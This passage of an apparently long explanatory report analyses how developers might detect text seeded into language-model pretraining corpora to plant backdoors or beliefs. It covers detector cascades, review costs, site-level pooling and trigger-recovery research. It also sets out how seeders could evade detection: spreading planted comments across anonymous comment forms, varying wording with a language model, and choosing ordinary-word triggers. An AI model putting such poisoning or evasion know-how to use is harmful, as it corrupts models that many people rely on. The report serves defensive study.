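At the opposite extreme, the filter also flags every legitimate document that the detector would wrongly flag. All of the detector's false positives are then in the 10% of documents it receives, so its false-positive rate on those documents is 1% instead of 0.1%. The overall rate is 0.10 × 0.01 = 0.1%, the same as for the detector alone. The table assumes that in this case the stages also miss the same seeded documents, and it includes an intermediate case.

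| At 1 seeded document in 100,000 | Independent errors | Partly shared | Fully shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall recall | 88.2% | 89.1% | 90% |
| Overall false-positive rate | 0.01% | 0.05% | 0.1% |
| Seeded documents flagged | 106,000 | 107,000 | 108,000 |
| Legitimate documents flagged | 1.2 million | 6 million | 12 million |
| Precision | 8% | 1.8% | 0.9% |

The filter saves the same amount of computing in all three columns because it passes on the same amount of text. Sharing slightly improves recall, since the filter loses only documents that the detector would have missed anyway.

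In screening for seeded text, the two stages seem likely to share many false positives, because both could flag honest writing on the subjects that seeders favour. Developers also tend to build both stages from the same material. O'Brien and colleagues trained their classifier on the same papers that had supplied the list's terms, and on labels from the same Llama model that had extracted those terms.

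The list had already flagged the web pages that Llama labelled, so the classifier was trained on examples of the list's mistakes, marked as harmless. This should reduce the mistakes that the list and the classifier share, but only where the labels are right. If Llama wrongly marks a page about COVID-19 as dangerous, the classifier learns to repeat the list's mistake.

One of Rathi and Radford's experiments suggests that a stronger classifier won't reliably correct bad labels. They trained a deliberately weak classifier, had it label new text, and trained a much stronger one on those labels. The stronger one was better than the weak one at classifying individual tokens but consistently worse at classifying whole documents, which is what most corpus filters do.

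Maini and colleagues scored text with both the 7-billion-parameter model and a smaller classifier and kept the higher score, so that either one could mark a document as harmful. This is the opposite of a cascade, and they chose it to miss as little as possible. Two independent detectors as good as the example detector would reach 99% recall this way, but their combined false-positive rate would nearly double, to 0.2%, and the larger model would have to read everything. Maini and colleagues' detectors were probably not independent, because the large model worked from the same scoring instructions that had produced the smaller one's training labels.

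Multiplying rates is most misleading when two good detectors run in sequence. If two detectors like the example detector made independent errors, together they would have 81% recall and a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000,000, and precision at the middle level would be 89%. But if the second detector repeats a tenth of the first one's false positives, the combined false-positive rate is 1 in 10,000 and precision drops to about 8%.

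A developer can measure the overlap by running both detectors on the same million random web pages. Both would wrongly flag about one page if their errors were independent, and about a hundred with a one-tenth overlap. At the middle level, only about ten of the million pages would be seeded, so a count near a hundred would be almost entirely shared mistakes.

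## What can human reviewers check and measure?

Human reviewers could judge flagged documents before a developer deletes them, or label documents so that the developer can measure the detector's error rates. Judging every flagged document takes a lot of work, and when seeding is very rare, the reviewers' mistakes far outnumber the seeded documents they correctly identify. Measuring the false-positive rate takes surprisingly little reading, but measuring recall is much harder.

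### The price of reading every flag

The example detector wrongly flags 12 million documents. Reading them at one minute each would take 200,000 hours, a year's work for 100 people, and would cost $4 million at $20 an hour. The reviewers would come across 225 seeded documents at the lowest seeding level, for nearly $18,000 each, and 108,000 at the middle level, for $37 each.

Reading the detector's flags would cost $4 million, about twelve times the $330,000 it cost to run an 8-billion-parameter detector over the whole corpus in the earlier example. The $4 million is also nearly half the price of renting the GPUs to train the 70-billion-parameter model.

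The $20 wage is near the top of the ordinary range for this work in the United States. ITPro's *Global demand for this one AI role has skyrocketed 283%* gives figures from the hiring company Deel showing that 30% of people who train AI systems earn $15 to $20 an hour for annotation and 19% earn $50 to $75. Futurism's *AI Grunt Work* reports that the contractor GlobalLogic paid the American raters of Google's AI $16 to $21 an hour.

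Rates elsewhere can be far lower. Infobae's *Las plataformas que entrenan IA contratan a médicos y abogados* (2026) reports that Outlier, a platform owned by Scale AI, advertises up to $7.50 an hour for work in Tagalog in the Philippines and up to $12.50 for Swahili in Tanzania. *Data Work Is Too Secretive. Big Tech Should be Held Accountable* (Dias, 2026) puts average pay in Brazil below $2 an hour. The wages for 200,000 hours could therefore range from under $400,000 to $15 million, before the contractor's fee. A developer can't simply pick the lowest rate, because reviewers need to read the language well and know something about the subject.

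The figure of one minute per document is a guess, and real working speeds vary even more than wages. In interviews described by the University of Queensland (2025), social media moderators in India said they routinely got around 1,500 items to review in an eight-hour shift, or about 19 seconds for each. A Guardian report, reproduced by Casilli in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)*, describes a rater of Google's AI who had 15 minutes to read, fact-check and rate about 500 words, after her employer cut the limit from 30 minutes.

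The average document in the example corpus has about 940 words, assuming roughly three words for every four tokens. Brysbaert (2024), in *How many words do we read per minute*, estimated from 190 studies that adults silently read English non-fiction at 238 words a minute. At that rate, a reviewer would need about four minutes to read the average document in full.

| Pace | Time per document | Hours for 12 million | Wages at $20 an hour | Per seeded document (250 seeded) | Per seeded document (120,000 seeded) |
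|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderators in India | 19 seconds | 64,000 | $1.3 million | $5,700 | $12 |
| Assumed here | 1 minute | 200,000 | $4 million | $18,000 | $37 |
| Reading in full | 4 minutes | 800,000 | $16 million | $71,000 | $150 |
| Fact-checking, at the Google rater's pace | 28 minutes | 5.6 million | $112 million | $500,000 | $1,000 |

A reviewer who spends one minute on a document reads about a quarter of it. That may be enough if the detector highlights the passage that raised its score. Without the highlight, the reviewer would probably not reach a planted comment at the bottom of a long article.

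### How reviewers' mistakes add up

A reviewer is in effect another detector, with a recall and a false-positive rate, so the same base-rate problem applies. If reviewers wrongly confirm only 1% of the legitimate documents they read, they produce 120,000 false positives. At the lowest level, they make at most 225 correct finds.

The next table assumes that reviewers confirm 1% of the legitimate documents and 70% of the seeded ones. The 70% comes from experiments on rare targets, described below.

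| | 250 seeded | 120,000 seeded | 12 million seeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeded documents flagged | 225 | 108,000 | 10.8 million |
| Of those, confirmed | about 158 | 75,600 | 7.6 million |
| Legitimate documents confirmed | 120,000 | 120,000 | 120,000 |
| Precision before review | 0.002% | 0.9% | 47% |
| Precision after review | 0.1% | 39% | 98% |

At the middle level, review saves nearly 11.9 million legitimate documents from deletion, at a cost of about 34 cents each, but it also leaves more seeded documents in the corpus. Deleting everything the detector flags leaves 12,000 seeded documents. If the developer deletes only what reviewers confirm, another 32,400 stay in, for a total of 44,400.

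### Why people miss rare targets

At the middle level, 0.9% of the flagged documents are seeded. Psychologists have tested how well people find targets that are about this rare, though mostly with images. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes a 2005 experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when 1% of the images did.

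The best evidence from real work comes from breast cancer screening. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, secretly added 100 old mammograms to a hospital's normal workload over nine months. Fifty showed cancers that doctors had since confirmed, and fifty came from women who had stayed cancer-free for at least two years. They added the mammograms slowly enough that cancers still made up only about 1% of the cases the 14 radiologists read. The radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers.

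Nine months later, six of the same radiologists read all 100 cases in a single session, knowing it was a study. They missed 12% of the cancers. All six found seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic. Evans and colleagues acknowledge that the two settings differed in more than the rarity of cancer, but they argue that the radiologists should have been more motivated in the clinic, where the patients seemed real.

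The 1% false alarm rate assumed above may be too low. The radiologists raised false alarms on 20% of the healthy cases in the clinic and 27% in the session, a difference that could be due to chance. Radiologists have good reason to accept many false alarms, because missing a cancer is much worse, and text reviewers could be stricter. But if text reviewers also wrongly confirmed 20% of legitimate documents, they would make 2.4 million mistakes, and precision after review at the middle level would be 3% instead of 39%.

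Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people needed more evidence before reporting one, but their ability to tell a target from a non-target did not reliably change. The shift in how much evidence they needed was large, but smaller studies tended to find larger shifts, so the average may be too high. The shift was also larger when people learned after every image whether they had been right.

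Text reviewers would usually get no such feedback, because nobody knows the right answers. The lack of feedback might not make them more accurate. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments in which people sorted items one at a time into categories without feedback. As one category became rarer, people expanded it to include items they had previously left out. Judging documents one by one is arguably closer to this task than to searching an image. Reviewers might therefore see seeding in more and more ordinary text, and each extra percentage point of false confirmations would add 120,000 mistakes.

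Most of the pooled experiments used targets in 2% to 5% of images, and few went below 1%. At the lowest seeding level, only one flagged document in about 53,000 is seeded, so a reviewer who spends a minute on each would see a seeded one about twice a year. People tend to stop taking alarms seriously when nearly all of them are false, which is known as alarm fatigue. Axelsson expected this of his security officer at a hundred false alarms a day, and a text reviewer would see nearly five times as many. Reviewers' attention may also drift. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) attributes most of the misses in an experiment with 60 people to this.

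*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe and colleagues tried seven ways to help people find more rare targets, including slower responses and searching in pairs. The only one that worked was short bursts of searching in which targets were common and people learned whether they had been right. These bursts also increased false alarms, which makes them unsuitable for a text reviewer with 12 million legitimate documents to read.

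Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, spread the practice through the task instead. Students looked for a letter T among Ls in 250 displays, a tenth of which contained a T. When the researchers mixed in another 50 displays that all contained a T and revealed the answer after each of these, the students found more of the Ts in the ordinary displays, and false alarms stayed rare. In a second experiment, the students looked for both Ts and Os, and the benefit for each letter depended on how often the extra displays contained it.

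Airports already do something similar by projecting false images of weapons into X-rays of passengers' bags. A developer could add 120,000 planted documents to the 12 million flagged ones for about $40,000 in reviewers' time, which would raise the share of seeded documents in the queue to at least 1%. The developer could then count how many of the planted documents the reviewers miss. But if the results for letters carry over to text, the reviewers would get better only at spotting documents that resemble the planted ones.

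### Language models as first reviewers

A language model could read the flagged documents before people do. They make up a thousandth of the corpus, so a 70-billion-parameter model could read them for about $2,900 at the rental price used earlier. Even if written explanations made the job ten times as expensive, it would cost less than 1% of what human review would. If the model judges each document in a fresh prompt, earlier documents can't affect its judgment, so it won't tire or shift its standards because seeded text is rare.

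There is little evidence on how well a model would do. The language-model judge that Furukawa and Oprea tested on planted maths records did no better than chance, although they had not asked it to look for planted text. In a role closer to this one, O'Brien and colleagues had Llama 3.3 70B judge about 75,000 web pages that their list of biological terms had flagged, and it marked about 11% as containing the unwanted knowledge. If a model dismissed the same share of the example detector's flags, people would have about 1.4 million documents left to read, and the cost would fall from $4 million to about $460,000.

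It is less clear whether the model dismissed the right pages. The researchers chose their prompt by testing it on labelled documents, most of them scientific papers or papers rewritten in other styles, so it may have been less accurate on ordinary web pages. With its threshold at 0.5, their second-stage classifier also removed 11% of the pages the list had flagged, but this agreement is weak evidence that the model was right, because the classifier was trained partly on Llama's labels.

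### What one document can reveal

These calculations assume that the reviewer can tell seeded text from legitimate text. This assumption is reasonable for some hidden triggers. If a page breaks off into several hundred random tokens, a reviewer can see within seconds that something is wrong, although a corrupted file might also be the cause.

Reviewers can't reasonably be expected to recognize a planted car review, because it can match a sincere one word for word. At the middle level, the detector flags 111 legitimate documents for every seeded one, so a reviewer who can't tell them apart makes the fewest mistakes by clearing every flagged document, which misses all the seeded ones. Better training or more time with the text wouldn't change this.

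Reviewers asked whether a document is seeded may instead answer an easier question, such as whether it praises Citroën a lot. They could agree almost perfectly on that and still be wrong about where the text came from, so high agreement between reviewers is weak evidence that their labels are right.

In the mammography study, a biopsy had settled whether each cancer was real. The biology labels that O'Brien and colleagues used also had a firmer basis, because a reader can see what a paper says about viruses. Whether a text was seeded usually depends on who posted it and why. A reviewer could investigate the author's other posts, but that would take roughly the 28 minutes in the table's last row, or more. For measurement, a developer can fully trust only the labels on documents it planted itself.

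### Measuring the false-positive rate

Suppose a detector's true false-positive rate is *f* and a developer runs it on *n* legitimate documents picked at random. The chance that it flags none of them is (1 − *f*)ⁿ, which is very close to e^(−*fn*) when *f* is small. This chance is 5% when *fn* equals the natural logarithm of 20, or almost exactly 3. So if the detector flags nothing, the developer can be 95% confident that:

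false-positive rate < 3 / *n*

Statisticians call this the rule of three.

| Rate to establish | What it would achieve with 90% recall | Legitimate documents needed, with none flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.9% precision at the middle level | 3,000 |
| 9 in a million | 50% precision at the middle level | 330,000 |
| 1 in a million | 90% precision at the middle level | 3 million |
| 2 in 100 million | 50% precision at the lowest level | 160 million |

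A detector's true false-positive rate has to be well below the bound for it to pass reliably. If the true rate is 1 in 2 million, the detector has only a 22% chance of getting through 3 million documents without a false alarm. After one false alarm, the developer can still establish the same bound, but would need about 4.7 million documents to do it.

Three million documents sound expensive to label, since checking each for a minute would cost $1 million. Fortunately nobody has to. When seeding is very rare, a random sample of the raw corpus is almost entirely legitimate already, so the developer can run the detector on it and count the flags. With base rate *b* and recall *r*, the exact relation is:

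share of corpus flagged = *f* + *b* × (*r* − *f*)

At the middle level, the example detector flags 0.1009% of the corpus, and its false-positive rate is 0.1%. At the lowest level, the two numbers are nearly identical. As long as the detector is more likely to flag seeded documents than legitimate ones, the flagged share is never below the false-positive rate, so the developer can use it as an upper limit on that rate without labelling any documents or knowing the base rate.

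After a full screening run, the developer can count the flags in all 12 billion documents by language and subject. This would reveal clusters of false positives that an overall average hides. A high rate in one subject could also mean that someone has seeded it heavily, so people would still need to read some of the flagged text.

The shortcut becomes less accurate as seeding becomes more common or the detector improves. At the highest seeding level, the example detector flags 0.19% of the corpus, almost twice its false-positive rate. At the middle level, a detector with 50% precision also flags documents at about twice its false-positive rate, because half of its flags are correct. In a sample of 10 million documents, though, that detector would flag only about 180, which one person could read in three hours.

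Reviewers can also estimate precision by reading a sample of flags, but the estimate is poor when precision is low. Suppose they read 1,000 random flags at the middle level and, as before, confirm 70% of seeded documents and 1% of legitimate ones. They would confirm about six of the nine seeded documents and ten legitimate ones, and report a precision of 1.6% when the true figure is 0.9%. At the lowest level, they would report about 1%, some 500 times too high, and almost every document they confirmed would be legitimate. The developer could correct for this by planting known documents in the queue to measure the reviewers' false-positive rate, but would need to measure it very precisely.

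### Measuring recall

Recall depends on how many seeded documents the detector misses, and those are among the unflagged documents. At the middle level, about one unflagged document in a million is seeded. A reviewer reading random unflagged documents at a minute each would need about eight years to come across one, at a cost of about $330,000, and might not recognise it.

To measure recall, the developer has to plant test documents and count how many the detector flags. If it flags 450 of 500, its recall on documents of that kind is between about 87% and 93%, with 95% confidence. Real seeders may write differently, so recall on their documents may fall outside that range.

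O'Brien and colleagues measured 98% recall for their biology filter's list of terms, but mostly on scientific papers like those that had supplied the terms. They broadened the test by including papers rewritten as lectures, articles and exams. However, a rewritten paper may keep more of the original's technical vocabulary than a blog post would, so recall may be lower on blog posts.

The test also included 1,027 real web pages that Llama had classified as containing the unwanted knowledge. All of these came from pages the list had already flagged, so the list was bound to catch every one, and adding them raised its measured recall from 98.0% to 98.2%. Web pages that explained the same biology in everyday words would never have entered the test, so it could not measure how many of them the list missed.

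The problem gets worse when an attacker adapts, as Kumar and Sahaym did by padding their poisoned passages, because the developer's planted documents stay the same while seeders revise theirs. Suppose the example detector catches 90% of ordinary seeded text but only 10% of text revised to evade it. If half of the seeded documents are revised, the detector's true recall is 50%. At the middle level, it would find 60,000 seeded documents instead of 108,000, but the developer would still measure 90% recall on the planted documents.

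A more realistic test would pay people to evade the detector, show them its results, and measure recall on the text they produce after many attempts. A more skilled or patient seeder could still evade detection more often, so even this recall figure is best treated as an upper limit.

### Why precision on a test set doesn't transfer

The same list of biological terms had a precision of 58% on one test set and 44% on another. The second set contained the first set plus the web pages that Llama had labelled, including 6,637 labelled harmless. The list had flagged all 6,637, so they counted as false positives and account for the whole drop in precision.

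Precision was lower still on the real corpus, where Llama classified only about 11% of the flagged web pages as containing the unwanted knowledge. That figure is the list's precision in actual use if those pages were a fair sample and Llama classified them correctly.

| Where the list runs | Share of documents that are targets | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| First test set | 43% | 58% |
| Second test set | 36% | 44% |
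| Pretraining corpus, by Llama's judgement | about 1% | about 11% |
| A corpus with 1 target in 100,000 | 0.001% | about 0.01% |

The last row is hypothetical. It keeps the list's 98% recall and its 8.42% flag rate in the pretraining corpus, and changes only how rare the targets are. One in every 8,600 flagged documents would be a target. In the example corpus, the list would flag about a billion documents, and reading them at a minute each would take about 8,400 person-years.

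## Can a defender improve the odds by judging sources and campaigns?

A developer can raise the example detector's precision far above 0.9% without improving the detector. They can pool weak evidence from related documents, such as the pages of one site, or search only where seeding is more likely than average. Either method can work very well against a careless seeder, but a careful one can undo much of the gain.

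### Pooling evidence by site

Suppose the example corpus comes from 120 million sites with 100 pages each, and the middle level's 120,000 seeded documents fill 1,200 of those sites. The developer still runs the example detector on every page, but acts on a site only if the detector flags at least 5 of its 100 pages.

On a seeded site about 90 pages trip it, so the rule catches all 1,200. A clean site has on average a tenth of a false alarm. If the detector's errors are independent, the chance of five on the same clean site is:

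(ways to choose 5 pages from 100) × 0.001⁵ × 0.999⁹⁵ ≈ 7 in 100 million

Six or more false alarms are so unlikely that they barely change the total. Among 120 million sites, the rule therefore flags about 8 clean ones, and precision is 1,200 out of 1,208, or 99%. Seeded sites are just as rare as seeded documents were, at 1 in 100,000, but the likelihood ratio has risen from 900 to about 14 million.

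This result depends almost entirely on the errors being independent. Suppose 1 in 10,000 clean sites is, say, a blog on AI risk, and the detector wrongly flags a tenth of its pages. These 12,000 sites average ten false alarms each, and 98% of them reach the threshold of five. The rule then flags about 11,700 clean sites, and precision falls to about 9%.

| | Single documents | Sites, independent errors | Sites, with 12,000 unlucky blogs |
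|---|---|---|---|
| Seeded and flagged | 108,000 documents | 1,200 sites | 1,200 sites |
| Legitimate and flagged | 12 million documents | 8 sites | 11,700 sites |
| Precision | 0.9% | 99% | 9% |

The blogs produce only 120,000 of the detector's 12 million false positives, or 1%, so a developer who measured only the average false-positive rate would not notice the problem.

In this case, a stricter threshold brings precision back to 98%. If the developer acts only on sites where at least 20 pages trip the detector, the rule still flags every seeded site but only about 24 of the blogs. This works because this seeder filled whole sites with planted text.

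Even a precision of 9% would be an improvement, because people can review 12,900 sites. At ten minutes each, the job would take 2,150 hours and cost about $43,000 at the $20 wage used earlier. Reading 12 million individual documents would cost about a hundred times as much. A reviewer who looks at a whole site may also see who runs it, when it started and what else it publishes.

Real sites vary enormously in size, so a fixed threshold would not work outside this example. On a clean site with 10,000 pages, the example detector raises ten false alarms on average, and a threshold of five flagged pages would wrongly flag 97% of such sites. A seeded site with four pages could never reach that threshold. The developer has to raise the threshold for larger sites and accept that very small sites provide too little evidence to pool.

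### What can link documents

The domain is the easiest link to use, because every crawled page comes with its address. It works well for a campaign that runs its own sites, as the Pravda network does, but badly on a blogging platform, where thousands of unrelated authors share one domain. The author's account is a better link there, if the page shows it, though a seeder can easily open new accounts.

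Near-identical wording can link pages on unrelated sites, but each extra copy shows only that somebody copied the text. A detector gives the same text the same score every time, so if it wrongly flags an article that has 400 copies, it flags all of them. A developer who treated those 400 flags as independent evidence would become nearly certain that the article was seeded, based on a single error.

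Timing can link accounts that have little else in common. The best-measured example is SynchroTrap, a system Facebook used to find fake and hijacked accounts that act together (Cao, Yang and colleagues, 2014, *Uncovering Large Groups of Active Malicious Accounts in Online Social Networks*). It records each action as an account, a time, and either the internet address the action came from or its target, such as a page the account "liked". Two actions match if they share an address or target and happen within a set time of each other, such as an hour.

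For each pair of accounts, SynchroTrap divides the number of matching actions by the number of distinct actions the two took over a period such as a week. It links the accounts if the result is high enough. It then discards any group of linked accounts with fewer than 200 members, because large groups are much more likely to be attacks.

In one month, SynchroTrap found 1,156 campaigns involving more than 2 million accounts. Facebook's security staff checked random samples and put its precision at 99.0% to 100%, depending on the kind of activity. Facebook's other detectors also covered three of these activities, where they had missed 87% of the accounts SynchroTrap found.

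Precision was lowest for fake likes, where about 7,300 of the 730,000 flagged accounts would have been innocent. Facebook had more than 600 million daily users at the time, so the false-positive rate was roughly 12 in a million. That rate is per account rather than per document, but it is close to the 9 in a million that a detector of seeded text would need for 50% precision at the middle level. None of the document detectors described earlier has demonstrated a rate nearly that low.

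Nobody measured SynchroTrap's recall, since the staff checked only accounts it had flagged. A campaign run from 150 accounts would escape simply because it falls below the minimum size. Cao and colleagues expected attackers to spread their actions over more time or more targets, and argued that this would cost them money. They also derived an upper limit on how many accounts could act on one target without being caught. With their example settings of one-hour windows over a week, the limit is about 10⁴⁹ accounts, so it offers no practical protection.

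A model developer can't simply copy the method, because Facebook records the internet address and exact time of every action, while a crawled page shows a name and a date at best. Even internet addresses can mislead, since some served more than 100,000 Facebook users a day. Political campaigns may also be harder to find than the fake likes and malicious photo uploads that SynchroTrap caught. *TrollMagnifier*, a paper on state-sponsored accounts on Reddit, describes such accounts as harder to detect than ordinary automated abuse.

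### Legitimate text that looks coordinated

A news agency's report can appear on hundreds of newspaper sites within an hour. Trade websites reprint companies' press releases word for word, and advocacy groups give their supporters a template letter to post under their own names. All of this resembles a seeding campaign to a program that looks for similar text on unrelated sites in the same few days. Li and colleagues, whose filter for image collections relies on shared patterns, caution that such a pattern isn't always malicious.

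If 1 document in 1,000 in the example corpus belonged to a legitimate group of this kind, the corpus would contain 12 million such documents and 120,000 seeded ones. A rule that flagged every coordinated document would have a precision of about 1%, hardly better than the example detector's. The 1-in-1,000 figure is a guess, and the true figure would depend on how much the developer had already deduplicated.

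Flagging only documents that are both coordinated and flagged by the detector works much better if the two tests err independently. The detector would then wrongly flag 12,000 of the 12 million legitimate documents and correctly flag 108,000 seeded ones, giving 90% precision. But press releases praise products and template letters push an opinion, so the detector would probably wrongly flag them more often than average. If it wrongly flagged 10% of them, precision would be 8%.

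People who coordinate honestly often disclose it. A newspaper usually credits the news agency, and a press release names the company behind it, so a developer could exempt documents that credibly identify their source. However, template letters often don't identify their source, and a seeder can invent one. Some cases also have no clear answer, such as an ordinary press release that a company sends out partly in the hope that chatbots will learn from it.

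### How a seeder would reply

A seeder can defeat the site rule by spreading the same 120,000 documents across more sites. In the table, each site still has 100 pages, and the detector's recall is assumed to stay at 90%.

| Seeded pages per site | Seeded sites | Caught with a threshold of 5 | Caught with a threshold of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,200 | 1,200 | 1,200 |
| 10 | 12,000 | nearly all | none |
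| 5 | 24,000 | 14,900 | none |
| 1 | 120,000 | fewer than 1 | none |
| *Clean sites flagged, for comparison* | | *11,700* | *24* |

A seeded site with ten planted pages triggers the detector about as often as one of the innocent blogs, so the stricter threshold that cleared the blogs also misses every seeded site. If each of many sites has only one planted comment, no site has multiple planted texts for a developer to pool.

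Wording is easy to vary too. Graf and colleagues point out that a language model can help an attacker mass-produce comments that don't duplicate one another. In their tests, deduplication had no effect on how many planted comments survived, perhaps because each one sat in a different article. *The Inverse Scaling Effect of Pre-Trained Language Model Surprisal* (2025), which used exact matching to look for the texts of reading experiments in two training corpora, warns that minor changes in wording can defeat it. A developer could compare documents by meaning instead, but that would also flag comments from people who sincerely prefer a Citroën to a Renault.

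A seeder who uses blog comments can spread them only so thinly. Reaching the middle level would take about 3 million comments. Common Crawl's August 2026 crawl covers 40.2 million hosts. If 3.4% of hosts show comments, as 3.4% of pages do, and 23% of those let anyone post without an account, only about 310,000 hosts are open, and the seeder would have to post about ten times on each. Filtering would remove most of the comments, and whether enough remained on any one host to pool would depend on how evenly the filter removed them across hosts. The lowest level needs only about 6,300 comments, so the seeder could post each one on a different host.

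### Searching where seeding is likelier

A developer who suspects a particular route can search only the documents that a seeder could have reached by it. This changes the odds before the detector runs:

odds in the searched part = odds in the whole corpus × (share of seeded documents in that part / share of legitimate documents in that part)

The fraction in brackets is a likelihood ratio, so choosing where to look works like an additional detector. Suppose all 120,000 seeded documents are ordinary pages with a planted comment. By the earlier estimate, about 1.5% of the pages in a finished corpus could contain such a comment, or 180 million documents in the example corpus. The last row of the table also assumes that the seeder used only pages where anyone can post without an account.

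| Where the detector runs | Documents | Base rate | Legitimate documents flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole corpus | 12 billion | 1 in 100,000 | 12 million | 0.9% |
| Pages with comments | 180 million | 1 in 1,500 | 180,000 | 38% |
| Pages where anyone can comment | 41 million | 1 in 340 | 41,000 | 73% |

The same detector's precision rises from 0.9% to 73% with no change in its error rates, and it has far less text to process. In practice the gain would be smaller. Pages with comments contain more opinion and argument than most, so their false-positive rate is probably above average. Recall may also fall, because a planted comment of 50 tokens is only 4% of an average document. The search would also miss everything a seeder published on their own sites.

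Graf and colleagues propose three changes to the data pipeline that use similar information. They haven't tested any of the changes, so no one knows how much seeding each would stop or how much legitimate text it would remove.

- **Comment-aware extraction** would strip out readers' comments or filter them separately, for instance by quality or age. Stripping them all avoids the base-rate problem, because the developer no longer tries to tell planted comments from sincere ones. The price is every honest comment in the corpus.
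- **Provenance-aware filtering** would flag or down-weight pages where anyone can post without an account. These are about 0.8% of crawled pages, so the overall loss would be small. Nearly four fifths of them run on WordPress, a popular program for blogs and other websites, so much of the loss would probably fall on small independent blogs.
- **Comparing crawls over time** would treat a page as riskier if new comments have appeared since an earlier crawl. Most new comments are sincere, so newness alone is weak evidence. It would be more useful for pooling, for example if hundreds of old articles on unrelated sites all gained a comment about Citroën in the same month. The developer would have to compare the copies before deduplication, which in Dolma 3's case keeps only the latest one.

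Website owners could also make seeding harder by requiring accounts, limiting how fast anyone can post, and using moderation tools that catch repetitive comments. Graf and colleagues found that 85% of the pages with comments they counted run on WordPress. Its default settings allowed anonymous comments when they tried it, so changing those defaults could close a large share of the open forms.

### Working backwards from the model

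A developer can also start from a trained model and, if testing reveals a trigger phrase, search the corpus for exactly that phrase. Such a search is feasible even across trillions of training tokens, as *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) shows with a tool that traces a model's outputs back to its training data.

An exact search can have almost no false positives. Suppose the trigger is a string of 12 random letters. There are about 10¹⁷ such strings, and the example corpus has about 6 × 10¹³ characters, at four per token. The chance that the string appears anywhere by accident is roughly 1 in 1,600. So even at the lowest seeding level, where only 0.002% of the example detector's flags are correct, nearly every document the search found would be planted. The developer could also use those documents to identify the sites and accounts the seeder used, then look there for other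 planted text that doesn't contain the trigger.

Finding the trigger is the hard part. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) released about 800 models of 1 billion to 70 billion parameters with planted behaviours, and tested several ways of recovering the triggers. They assumed the defender has the model and knows which bad behaviour to look for, but has no access to the training data.

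The simplest method did best. The researchers inserted about 24,000 random tokens, one at a time, into some 150 test prompts and ranked them by how often the model showed the bad behaviour. The planted trigger came first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and in the top three in 17. Three other methods, which adjust a string step by step to provoke the bad behaviour, never found the trigger. Instead they produced jailbreaks, which are strings that bypass a model's safeguards whether or not anyone has planted a trigger.

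The successful method was tested under favorable conditions. Hughes and colleagues added the real trigger to the list of candidates and inserted each candidate at the position where the trigger had appeared in training. A developer who didn't know the trigger would have to try every possibility. For two-token triggers drawn from 24,000 tokens, that means 576 million ordered pairs, and testing each on 150 prompts would take 86 billion tests. The researchers had also planted the triggers through further training in which 1% to 10% of the examples were poisoned, at least a thousand times the share at the middle level.

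The ranking also produces false positives. In one model, 97% of random tokens made it label harmful requests as safe, so ranking first did not distinguish the trigger from other tokens. A further check of how each candidate affects the model's internal workings removed most of the false candidates and kept nearly all the real triggers.

In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) describe a scanner that doesn't need the trigger on a list. Poisoned models tend to memorise planted examples, so the scanner gets a model to reproduce pieces of its training data and searches them for the trigger. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with fixed planted outputs and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. With only 13 clean models tested, the true false-alarm rate could still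 be as high as 21%.

Memorised examples can be hard to elicit. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a model with a planted behaviour related to Harry Potter. When the model generated 512 short texts without a prompt, only one was related to that behaviour.

Testing may also turn up a different phrase from the one planted in the corpus. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that words other than the planted trigger can set off the harmful behaviour. In *ToxScreen*, a model trained to react to phrases about Joe Biden also reacted to "Donald Trump" and "Barack Obama". A search for those names would return a huge number of innocent pages. If testing instead turned up an unusual phrase that nobody planted, a search for it would return nothing even if the corpus were poisoned, so an empty result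 is poor evidence that the corpus is clean.

Even a search for the right phrase can return too many pages to check. One of the triggers in *ToxScreen* was "pls", and if 1 document in 1,000 contains it, the search returns 12 million pages. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found that triggers made of ordinary text worked better than rare strings, so seeders have a reason to choose such triggers.

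Working backwards also requires training a model first. A developer might save computing by training a small model on the same corpus and testing that. A 600-million-parameter model would take less than 1% of the computing that a 70-billion-parameter model needs. Souly and colleagues' 250 documents worked on both the smallest and largest models they tested, but nobody has checked whether they would still affect a 600-million-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens.

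A planted belief has no set phrase to search for. One attack in *ToxScreen* made models negative about a particular person whenever that person came up, and a tester would have to suspect this before testing for it. But once a developer has noticed an odd belief, they can narrow the search to documents on that subject. Suppose a model strongly prefers Citroën to Renault, and 2 million documents in the example corpus compare the two, including all 120,000 seeded documents. About 1 in 17 of those 2 million documents is seeded. A detector with 90% recall and a 5% false-positive rate, fifty times the example detector's, would still reach 53% precision.

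The developer would first need a reason to think someone had planted the belief, since a model may prefer Citroën simply because most reviewers do. If the developer compares 10,000 pairs of products and ordinary text makes 1% of the results look suspicious, the developer will have to investigate about 100 preferences that nobody planted.

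## What precision makes a detector worth running?

A detector is worth running if the harm it prevents by removing seeded documents outweighs the expense of screening and the loss of legitimate text. The required precision can be far below 1%, because keeping one seeded document may do thousands of times more harm than discarding one legitimate document. But a detector may be worthless even when most of its flags are right, if it misses enough seeded documents for the attack to succeed.

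### The break-even rule

Let *G* be the gain from removing a seeded document and *L* the loss from removing a legitimate one. Deleting every flagged document pays on average if:

precision × *G* > (1 − precision) × *L*

Rearranging gives:

precision > *L* / (*G* + *L*)

The right-hand side is the break-even precision. If removing a seeded document is worth $99 and losing a legitimate one costs $1, the break-even precision is 1%. A developer should then act on a detector's flags even if its precision is 2%, meaning 98 in 100 flags are wrong.

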